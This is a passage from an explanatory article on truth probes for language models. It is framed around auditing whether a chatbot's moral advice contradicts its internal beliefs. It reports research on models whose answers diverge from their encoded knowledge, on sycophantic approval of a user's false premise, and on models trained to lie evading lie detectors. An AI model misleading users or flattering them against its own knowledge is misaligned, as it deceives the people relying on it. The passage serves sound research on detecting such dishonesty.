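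The auditor should report both readings as well as the average. If a claim reads 0.8 and its negation reads 0.7, averaging 0.8 with 1 − 0.7 gives 0.55. That looks like mild uncertainty, but the probe scored both statements as mostly true. Averaging works only if the probe can handle negation, and several truth probes can't.

### Finding the direction without labels

People supplied the labels in the procedure above, which is a limitation if the aim is to learn what a model knows about questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes a yes-or-no question and writes it out twice, once answered "Yes" ($x^+$) and once "No" ($x^-$). It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and does the same for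 "No", so that the word itself no longer separates them. It then trains a probe of the logistic form to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = [\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is small when the probabilities of the two answers add up to nearly 1. A probe could make it zero by assigning 0.5 to every answer, so the confidence term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, for a total of 0.05. With 0.5 and 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25, for a total of 0.25.

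These formulas don't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the more accurate one, so their evaluation used labels to that small extent.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, story endings and general-knowledge questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. (A sixth model was left out of the average because it had trained on most of the datasets.) When they put a list of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A list of *correctly* answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result is therefore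 not clear evidence that the model had stopped giving answers it still encoded.

### Alice's opinion

CCS assumes that few features other than truth are consistent and confident in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can meet both conditions by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could track whether the question is about medicine, giving 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of medical questions, and the reverse for all other questions. Each pair adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so both terms of the CCS loss are zero, even though the probe has learned nothing about whether the answers are true.

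The proof shows that such probes exist but doesn't show that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added to each prompt a sentence in which a character called Alice gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review. With DeepMind's Chinchilla model, CCS and other methods that use no labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive or negative.

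In a subtler version, the prompt stated that Alice dislikes capitalism and answers wrongly whenever a text is about a company, but it did not include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted the answer she would have given. The other methods that use no labels stayed accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues mention another explanation for the film-review result. The prompt contained Alice's word ("positive" or "negative") followed by the answer being tested, so the probe may have detected only whether the two words matched. The effect was also weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, and the researchers had to repeat the opinion emphatically to get a similarly clear result.

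Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial fix. The method averages the two activations in each pair, which should cancel most of the information about which answer is true, and groups pairs with similar averages. Normalising each group separately then removes whatever distinguishes the groups, such as Alice's opinion. In Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS on the Alice prompts from 56% to 77%, compared with 85% for a probe trained with labels. However, few of the original CCS probes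 in that model had tracked Alice's opinion, and most had performed at about chance.

Grouping the pairs doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. On a set of true and false claims that included common misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. This gap remained after grouping. The labelled probe was 81% accurate with either prompt.

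This matters for moral advice because users state opinions. A parent who writes "I know antibiotics would have helped her" is in Alice's position, and a probe trained without labels on such conversations might track the parent's opinion. The auditor can guard against this by training the probe on labelled statements in which a speaker is wrong as often as right, so that the speaker's opinion doesn't help predict the label. Undisputed facts are easy to find, so an audit of ordinary advice has little reason to give up labels. But labels record what people take to be true, and as Farquhar and colleagues point out, there is no well-defined way to establish what the model itself knows.

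### What labelled probes have found

Azaria and Mitchell built an early labelled probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes it as a small neural network, rather than a weighted sum, that read five of the 32 layers in OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B. Azaria and Mitchell trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

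In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used harder material, the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to catch common misconceptions. These questions resemble the parent's premise more than statements about cities do. Li and colleagues turned the benchmark into 5,918 pairs of questions and answers and trained a separate linear probe on each attention head in LLaMA-7B. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens.) The probes on many heads did no better than chance, and the best was 83.3% accurate. That figure is probably slightly too high, because they picked the best of many heads using the same data they used to measure its accuracy. A second direction, at right angles to the first, also beat chance, so a probe that uses a single direction discards some information.

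Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred well between topics in the larger LLaMA-2 models. Bao and colleagues tested whether all models have a truth direction that works this broadly. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions. The negated versions were about the same facts, so a direction that represents truth should still separate true statements from false ones.

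| Models (base and chat versions) | Topics on which probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 (base), 6 of 6 (chat) |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that earlier failures on negated statements came from the models rather than the probes. In support, they found that four kinds of probe performed similarly in the stronger models. But their criterion for success was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. All eight models belong to the Llama family, so something other than capability that changed between generations, such as the training data, could explain the pattern. An auditor can't assume that a given model has a consistent truth direction, but can run the same test on it with little effort before probing moral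 premises.

### Whether the probe has memorised its task

A probe's high accuracy might reflect what the probe can learn by itself rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a control task to measure this while probing ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

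A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was about as accurate at identifying parts of speech but much better at memorising, which is a reason to prefer linear probes for an audit.

To adapt this to truth, the auditor has to attach the random labels to something that recurs across statements. If every statement got its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new statements, however much it had memorised. The auditor could instead give each city a random label, so that every statement about Paris counts as "true" and every statement about Lima as "false". The probe's accuracy on new statements about the same cities would then show how far it relies on recognising cities.

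*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to a different shortcut. Its probes separate hidden states that succeed from those that fail, which they could have done using only each state's position in the sequence. One of its controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had learned more than position.

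*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the ideal solution to one is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for any real linguistic task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the model had random weights. The control score must therefore depend on both the probe and the activations, some of which make words easier to identify than others. Low selectivity is best treated as inconclusive, as it is in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research.

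As a separate check, Bao and colleagues tested their probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained model and between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random copy. The separation must therefore have come from the model's training rather than from the probes. Neither check would reveal that a probe tracks common beliefs, because a model can learn those from its training too.

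### When the probe and the answer disagree

The case for probing a model instead of asking it depends on evidence that probes and answers sometimes disagree. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues report a 40% difference in accuracy between their probe and the answers LLaMA-7B wrote. They take this as a sign that the model has information it doesn't express. But the comparison favours the probe, because guessing whether an answer is true or false is right half the time, and writing a true answer to a question designed to elicit a false one is much harder.

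*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods more closely by having both judge the same answers. It used two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets.

| Dataset | GPT2-XL asked | GPT2-XL probed | GPT-J asked | GPT-J probed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| Science exam questions | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
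| True and false assertions | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Probing did better every time, by margins from under 1 point to over 20. Liu and colleagues distinguish three reasons a probe's result might differ from the model's answer.

One type of disagreement between a model and a probe is *confabulation*, in which the model answers confidently and wrongly while the probe is unsure. For example, a chatbot might state confidently that antibiotics help with colds when the calibrated probe gives that claim a probability of 0.5. The probe does better in such cases mainly because its confidence matches its accuracy more closely, not because it has found a hidden correct answer.

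Under *heterogeneity*, asking the model works better on some questions and probing works better on others. On the general and science questions, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two improved on the probe alone in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, so each had information the other lacked.

In the remaining category, the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues call this *deception*, following earlier papers, but say they make no claim about intentions. A conflict between a model's probed beliefs and the premises of its moral advice would produce the same pattern. They found a significant number of cases only among the true and false assertions, where the probe also made many errors. Both models did little better than chance when asked about those assertions,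 and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the results.

The probe also did better partly because it had been trained on labelled examples and the models had not. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers and then queried it, it scored 6.9 points higher than the probe on the science questions and 4.0 higher on the assertions, but 1.7 lower on the general questions.

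Both models are far weaker than current chatbots, so the proportions may not carry over, but the categories are still useful. A low probe reading alongside a confident answer isn't enough to establish a conflict, because confabulation and ordinary probe error also produce disagreements. The auditor can narrow the possibilities by asking the model directly, in a separate conversation, whether antibiotics help people recover from colds. If the answer is no and the negation-averaged reading is near 0, both results contradict the premise of the model's advice to the parent. If the answer is yes and only the probe reading contradicts the premise, the auditor has to decide whether to trust the probe over all of the model's answers.

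## Whether a truth probe measures belief

A truth probe learns from labels that record what is true, but an auditor who trusts it over the model's answers assumes that it measures what the model takes to be true. The two match for a claim like "Paris is in France", which any decent model gets right. They differ where the model is mistaken, and the audit has to handle those cases correctly.

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that antibiotics help with colds. Its advice to the parent is then an honest error. A probe that measured belief would give the premise a high score, but one that measured truth would give it a low score, and the auditor would wrongly report that the model's advice conflicts with its beliefs.

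A probe can be right where the model is wrong, even though it has only the model's activations to work with. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain how with an analogy. Someone whose uncle gives reliably wrong stock tips can make good forecasts by reversing the tips. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his opinions and he doesn't trade on them. Training a probe likewise rewards any use of the activations that predicts the labels.

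High accuracy can be evidence against a probe as a measure of belief. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 statements. A perfect measure of its beliefs would match the truth labels 95% of the time. A probe that scores 97% must match the labels on at least 20 of the statements the model is wrong about, and on those its output differs from the model's belief.

Researchers usually train probes on statements that the model almost certainly knows, so that truth and belief coincide. This keeps misleading labels out of the training data, but it also means the data can't show whether the probe has learned truth or belief.

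### Other properties that fit the labels

A probe may have learned something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark showed that it could rely on how probable a sentence is. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would fit the usual training statements about as well as truth does: most people believe the statement, it appears in textbooks, scientists accept it, anyone can verify it online, or it is socially acceptable to say. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" has all of these properties, while "Rome is the name of a country" has none.

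The antibiotics premise distinguishes some of them. Many people believe it and scientists reject it, so a probe for popular belief might give it a high reading and a probe for scientific acceptance a low one. Social acceptability could affect the readings for other moral answers. For example, a chatbot might tell someone that it is fine to visit their father less often, because people with advanced dementia don't notice who visits. A probe might give that premise a low reading only because it is unkind to say.

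Better training data can rule out some of these properties. For example, including common misconceptions helps separate truth from popular belief. But to separate truth from scientific acceptance, researchers would need false statements that scientists accept, and nobody could label those with confidence. Mistaken labels make the problem worse. Levinstein and Herrmann found "Humans have five senses" among the statements that Azaria and Mitchell used to train their probe, and labeling it as plainly true rewards a probe for matching textbook claims.

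### The negation experiments

Levinstein and Herrmann tested whether such probes still worked on negated statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe for LLaMA-30B, a 60-layer Meta model from 2023, and kept the best of ten probes at each of three late layers. They trained the probes on affirmative statements about other topics, then tested them on statements about scientific facts or companies and on negated versions of those statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

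| Test topic | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6% | 37.3–40.8% | 52.6–60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6% | 43.1–55.5% | 56.7–62.9% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. Five of the six results without extra training were worse than that. The probes were right on about 82% of the plain facts, so a probe whose answers stayed the same when "not" was added would have scored about 18% on the negated ones. The actual scores suggest that adding "not" reversed some of the probes' answers, but fewer than half.

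The extra training included negated statements from the other topic and the plain version of every test statement. The probes still did only slightly better than guessing, and Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth.

Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses no labels, did no better. Its loss fell almost to zero, but its accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers, the probes gave plain statements an average score of 0.97 or 0.99 and negated ones 0.04 or 0.01, so they had learned to detect negation. Levinstein and Herrmann also point out that this loss can't recover degrees of belief, because scores of 0.99 and 0.01 always get a lower loss than 0.6 and 0.4, even if the model is unsure.

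These results are old, and using late layers may have made the probes less accurate. Bao and colleagues' probes handled negation well in stronger Llama models, so an auditor today can probably train a probe that does too. That would rule out one alternative explanation of the probe's accuracy, but a probe that tracks what textbooks assert could also handle negation.

### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

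A language model may also have no beliefs to measure. In a 2021 paper, Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued that a basic language model only predicts which words follow which. On his view, it can store knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but it doesn't literally know anything, just as Wikipedia doesn't literally "know" where Burundi is.

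Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she needs beliefs about companies to get them. Similarly, telling true statements from false ones may help a model predict the next word.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes one way a model could develop a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The researchers trained a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. Telling the two apart helped the model predict later words, and it developed a direction that separated them. The researchers found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. True and false statements plausibly cluster in online text too, since someone who writes that antibiotics cure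 colds is more likely to get the next medical claim wrong.

This suggests that a language model could have beliefs, but it doesn't show that any particular model does. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that some tasks give a system little reason to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, and they treat whether a model has them as a largely empirical question. The toy result also complicates the case for belief, because a model can predict better by representing whether the *writer* is reliable, and it could do that without having a settled view of its own.

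### Four criteria for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) proposes four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where the interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. For the antibiotics premise, the auditor would probe easier medical statements, such as "Viruses cause colds" and "Penicillin is an antibiotic", along with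 false counterparts. If the probe gets many of these wrong, its reading for the premise is weak evidence of what the model believes. The test should exclude the premise itself, because the model may have a false belief about it.

Coherence means that readings for related statements fit together. "Taking antibiotics speeds recovery from a cold" should get about the same reading as the original premise, and its negation should get the opposite reading. "Antibiotics help people recover from colds, and Paris is in France" shouldn't get a higher reading than the claim about antibiotics alone. High readings for both "Viruses cause colds" and "Antibiotics have no effect on viruses" would be hard to reconcile with a high reading for the premise. People have some inconsistent beliefs too, so the auditor looks for a reasonable degree of fit.

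Uniformity means the same method of reading the activations works across subjects. The auditor could train one probe on cities and numbers and another on medicine, then compare how they classify the premise. If only the medical probe classifies it as false, that probe may be responding to something particular to medical text. Herrmann and Levinstein say this requirement is partly for the investigator's benefit. A model might track truth differently for every subject, but then nobody could use a probe to learn its beliefs about a new subject. Marks and Tegmark found that plain and negated statements about cities can have different truth directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as weak evidence against uniformity.

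Use means that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output. One way to test this is steering, which adds a vector to the activations. In grammar, the expected change is easy to predict. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely than "are" as the next word. The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it also depends on the model's other aims. If the model approves of the parent's decision to please them, changing its representation of what antibiotics do may not change the verdict.

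When a moral answer conflicts with a probed belief, the auditor can't require the representation to guide that answer in the usual way. The representation must instead affect something else the model does, such as its reply to a direct question about colds or the treatment it recommends to a doctor. If it has no such effect, calling it a belief adds nothing and there is no conflict to report.

No single criterion is enough to show that a probe measures belief. Azaria and Mitchell selected their probe for accuracy, and it failed on negated sentences. Contrast-Consistent Search selects for a kind of coherence, but in LLaMA-30B it produced a probe that detected whether a sentence contained the word "not".

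### Cases where the model is wrong

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds that a representation must be able to be mistaken. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this requirement redundant, because anything that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. But probes learn from truth labels, so the auditor still needs to test separately whether a probe matches the model's belief when that belief is wrong.

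An auditor can collect false statements that the model endorses however the question is worded. If the probe classifies them as true, it is tracking what the model endorses rather than what is true. If the probe classifies them as false, it may be tracking truth instead of belief, or the model may be endorsing claims it doesn't believe. Researchers can help separate these explanations by using an implanted fact, a false claim they train into the model, because they know in advance what the model should believe.

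*Did You Lie?* comes close to such a test, although it evaluates lie detectors instead of truth probes. The researchers trained 13 models to lie and confirmed the models' hidden beliefs from their written reasoning. They tested detectors that used activations or the probabilities of output words. Median balanced accuracy, which averages performance on lies and honest answers, was 0.81–0.85 for the original models when prompted to lie. It fell to 0.50–0.65 for the models trained to lie, where guessing would score 0.5. A detector that works when a model lies on request may fail when a model has been trained to say things it doesn't believe.

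Levinstein and Herrmann suggest using probabilities as labels for uncertain beliefs. For example, if the prompt says that someone draws a ball at random from an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, the model should give "The ball drawn is purple" a probability of 0.4. Researchers could use such statements to test whether a middling probe reading corresponds to a middling degree of belief, which they can't do with only "true" and "false" labels.

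### The criteria applied

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) tested language models against all four criteria, using linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that held across subjects, which supports uniformity. Steering along the probe directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which supports use. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads.

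This is the most direct evidence so far that truth probes can find something like belief, and considerably more favourable than the 2023 experiments. The coherence result is the main concern for an audit, because an auditor probes one premise at a time. If related statements can get inconsistent readings, a low reading for "Antibiotics help people recover from colds" may partly reflect the wording. The auditor should probe several wordings and report how much the readings vary. A flag that appears for only one of five paraphrases is weak evidence of a conflict.

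Larger models won't necessarily fix this. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) measured consistency through multiple-choice questions and found that it didn't improve with model size alone. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also led to more logical failures. Because the study tested answers, it doesn't show how probe readings would change.

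### Inferring belief from behaviour

Smolin and Wilder base their behavioural study on an interpretationist idea from Goldstein and Lederman. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. Smolin and Wilder test whether such predictions work, but they don't claim that this is what belief is.

For each case, such as whether a given patient has kidney disease, they treat the model's degree of belief as an unobserved number $z$ between 0 and 1. They collected one stated probability, two ratings on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions per case. For decision $j$, they assume

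$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model becomes more likely to choose "yes" than "no" when $\text{logit}(z)$ exceeds $-\alpha_j/\beta_j$. One value of $z$ has to account for all 16 responses, so a model that contradicts itself fits badly. Allowing two unobserved numbers per case brought no detectable improvement in prediction.

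Twelve of the decisions tested whether the wording mattered. One version told the model to act if the probability was above 33%. Another offered a bet that would win two points or lose one, and a third made a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm. All three have the same break-even point. Weaker models responded differently to the three versions, often requiring a higher probability before they would bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect. For the best models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance.

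An auditor could apply this method to the parent's case without a probe. The auditor would ask the model, in separate conversations that never mention the parent, how likely antibiotics are to speed recovery from a cold, whether it would bet on this at various odds, and whether a clinic that cared only about quick recovery should prescribe them. If the model declines to act on the claim when the break-even probability is 33%, 20% or 10%, but acts on it at 5%, it is behaving as if the claim has a 5–10% chance of being true. If it then tells the parent they were right because antibiotics will cure the cold sooner, its advice conflicts with its behaviour in the other conversations.

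This method would also work on closed chatbots, and its result is closer to a degree of belief than a probe reading is. But to estimate $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, the auditor would need the model's responses to many other medical claims. Smolin and Wilder used roughly 320 of the 500 cases in each domain for this. Their cases also involved uncertain facts about a single instance, such as one patient's illness or one experiment's result, so the method may work differently for settled general facts about antibiotics.

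The method can't detect a falsehood that the model maintains in every setting, because the inferred belief would match the falsehood. It should be better at detecting flattery, such as approving of antibiotics only to please the parent, because the other conversations don't include anyone to flatter. A probe is the most useful addition when the auditor suspects consistent misreporting, though the results for models trained to lie suggest that activation-based methods may work poorly in that case too.

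Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can differ between conversations. They had two models write several lines of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning came before. A belief inferred from one conversation may therefore differ from the one behind the model's advice in another.

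Philosophers disagree about whether to start from behaviour or from activations. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in language models, because the models only produce text and can't collect on a bet. Friedman and Duede argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that methods for reading beliefs from internal states are too fragile and should be grounded in behaviour. Smolin and Wilder's results favour behaviour, at least for capable models making one-off decisions.

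A model's behaviour could also help identify the reason behind its verdict. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) has models choose between pairs of profiles with graded attributes, then compares each model's stated most important attribute with the one inferred from its choices. Reversing the medical fact in the parent's story tests a stated reason in much the same way.

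### A sentence that every truth probe gets wrong

In the blog post *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma argues that no probe can capture truth in general. The argument adapts the logician Alfred Tarski's result that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own complete definition of truth.

A truth probe misclassifies the sentence "The truth probe classifies this sentence as false" whichever label it gives. If the probe classifies the sentence as false, the sentence is true, and if the probe classifies it as true, the sentence is false. This applies to any probe, linear or not, as long as the language can describe the probe and its output, as English can.

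Allowing scores between 0 and 1 solves only part of the problem. The classic paradox "This sentence is not true" can then score 0.5, because its score $x$ must equal $1 - x$. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" still has no stable score. At any score below 0.5 it would be true and should get 1, and at 0.5 or above it would be false and should get 0.

Jansma tried this on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe was trained on 120 sentences and was 94% accurate on 36 others. It classified "This sentence is written in English" correctly, but its scores for the self-defeating sentences showed no clear pattern.

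This argument matters very little for ordinary empirical premises. It guarantees an error on sentences about the probe's own output, and a probe could make that error while being right about every claim in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* entry shows that a paradox can also arise when sentences refer to each other in a cycle, even if none mentions itself. An auditor should therefore leave out any premise that depends, even indirectly, on the probe's results, such as "This chatbot passed its truth audit", though few parents will ask about such premises.

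The argument is also about detecting truth, while the audit only needs to detect belief. If the model doesn't believe the sentence "The belief probe reports that the model does not believe this sentence," and the probe correctly reports this, then the sentence is true and the model has failed to believe something true. This isn't a contradiction, because a faithful belief probe only has to match the model's beliefs, and the model can be wrong. Jansma accepts that truth probes are useful and objects only to treating them as oracles.

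### Which conclusions need belief

Functionalists hold that a belief is whatever state plays the right role, such as responding to evidence and guiding action. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria fit this view, and Mendozza and Søgaard say that their results support attributing beliefs to language models on a minimal version of it. Interpretationists attribute beliefs based on behavior, without requiring any particular internal state. If a probe classifies the antibiotics premise as false but the model acts in every setting as though it were true, an interpretationist would say that the model believes it. Someone who looks for an internal representation might suspect that the model is hiding its belief. The audit would therefore report an honest error on the interpretationist view, but possibly a conflict on the other.

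Some sceptics reject both descriptions. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that on a given occasion, words get their meaning from the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. If so, the chatbot never claimed that antibiotics help. The parent would still read the sentence as ordinary English and might ask for the drug again. The auditor could therefore compare the probe reading with what a reader would take the answer to claim.

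*Language Without Propositions* raises an objection more damaging to the audit. In it, Mácha argues that current models have no internal representation of propositions as things that can be true or false, so truth can't constrain what they write. If so, a truth probe has nothing to find. Mendozza and Søgaard's steering results count against this view, though a sceptic could reply that the direction represents something else, such as what people commonly assert. The moderate coherence they found gives the sceptic some support, because rewording a sentence shouldn't change the proposition it expresses.

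An auditor doesn't have to settle this debate before using the results, because the possible conclusions require different things.

| Conclusion about the antibiotics answer | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A doctor should check the answer | Flagged answers are wrong more often than others |
| The model has information that counts against the premise | The probe is accurate on similar statements and hasn't just memorised its task |
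| The model made an honest error | The reading follows the model even where the model is wrong |
| The model needs better honesty, not more medical knowledge | The model uses the information in other answers |
| The model knowingly misled the parent | Belief in the full sense, and an intention to mislead |

To decide whether to send an answer to a doctor, the auditor only needs a record of how often flags turn out to be useful, not a theory of belief. To diagnose an honest error, the auditor also needs evidence that the probe tracks what the model believes, because a probe that tracks truth would make the error look like a conflict between the model's belief and its answer. Accusing the model of knowingly misleading the parent would also require evidence of intention, which a representation could fail to provide even if it met all four criteria.

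## How truth probes perform on the kinds of claim that moral answers rest on

Researchers usually train and test truth probes on short, affirmative, undisputed statements like "Paris is in France", which few people have moral feelings about. The premises of moral answers differ from such statements in several ways, and any of these differences could cause a probe that is accurate on statements about cities to fail.

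| Premise of a moral answer | How it differs | A similar statement from a probe study |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics help people recover from colds | Causal | Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina |
| Antibiotics rarely cause side effects in children | Statistical | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Antibiotics do not shorten colds | Negated | The city of Paris is not in Australia |
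| Lobsters feel pain | Contested | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate |
| People with advanced dementia don't notice who visits | Morally loaded | I told the jury the correct information |

Some of these matches are poor. The statement about zolpidem comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who took about 5,900 true and false claims about drugs from a medical database. A model can learn a drug's indication, or accepted use, as a pairing of two names, much as it learns which country a city is in. But the premise about antibiotics is about how a cold would go with and without the drug. The statement about Paris and Marseille involves a number, but it isn't about how often something happens.

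### Two directions for truth

Early probes that learned from affirmative statements often failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure by proposing that models separate true statements from false ones along two directions. The general direction, $t_G$, works the same way for all statements. The polarity direction, $t_P$, points one way for affirmative statements and the opposite way for negated ones. They model an activation $a$ as

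$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

A difference-of-means probe that sees only affirmative statements learns the direction $t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements, the true and false ones differ along $t_G - t_P$. How well the probe separates them depends on the product of the two:

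$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on them, and if $t_P$ is longer, it classifies true negated statements as false. Suppose $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2), so the probe's direction is (1, 2).

| Statement | Activation, with $\mu$ subtracted | Score |
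|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 |

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves the vector (1, 0), which scores both true statements 1 and both false ones −1.

Bürger and colleagues report the same two-dimensional pattern in models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. Two dimensions were also enough for German statements and for statements joined by "and" or "or". Kumar and colleagues used the general direction for their truth probe and tested it on 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models. The median AUROC was 0.96. But when the threshold let only 1% of false statements pass as true, the median share of true statements that passed was 50%. An audit depends on readings of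 individual statements, and a probe with an excellent AUROC can still leave many of those readings unclear.

Comparisons can reverse a probe's readings, just as negation can. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probe results with classifiers given only a statement's wording. When Marks and Tegmark's probes were trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, they were 7% accurate in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% accurate in the 70-billion one. The wording-only classifier scored 0%, presumably because a pair of numbers that makes a "larger than" statement true makes the matching "smaller than" statement false. Wording doesn't explain why the probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary, since the wording-only classifier scored only 49% there. Even so, an auditor who wants to probe "The risk from the drug is smaller than the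 risk from the illness" should train on comparisons in both directions.

### Layers, steps and instructions

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of four open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using nine tasks that require increasing amounts of work.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Paris is in France |
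| F1 | One fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | A count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
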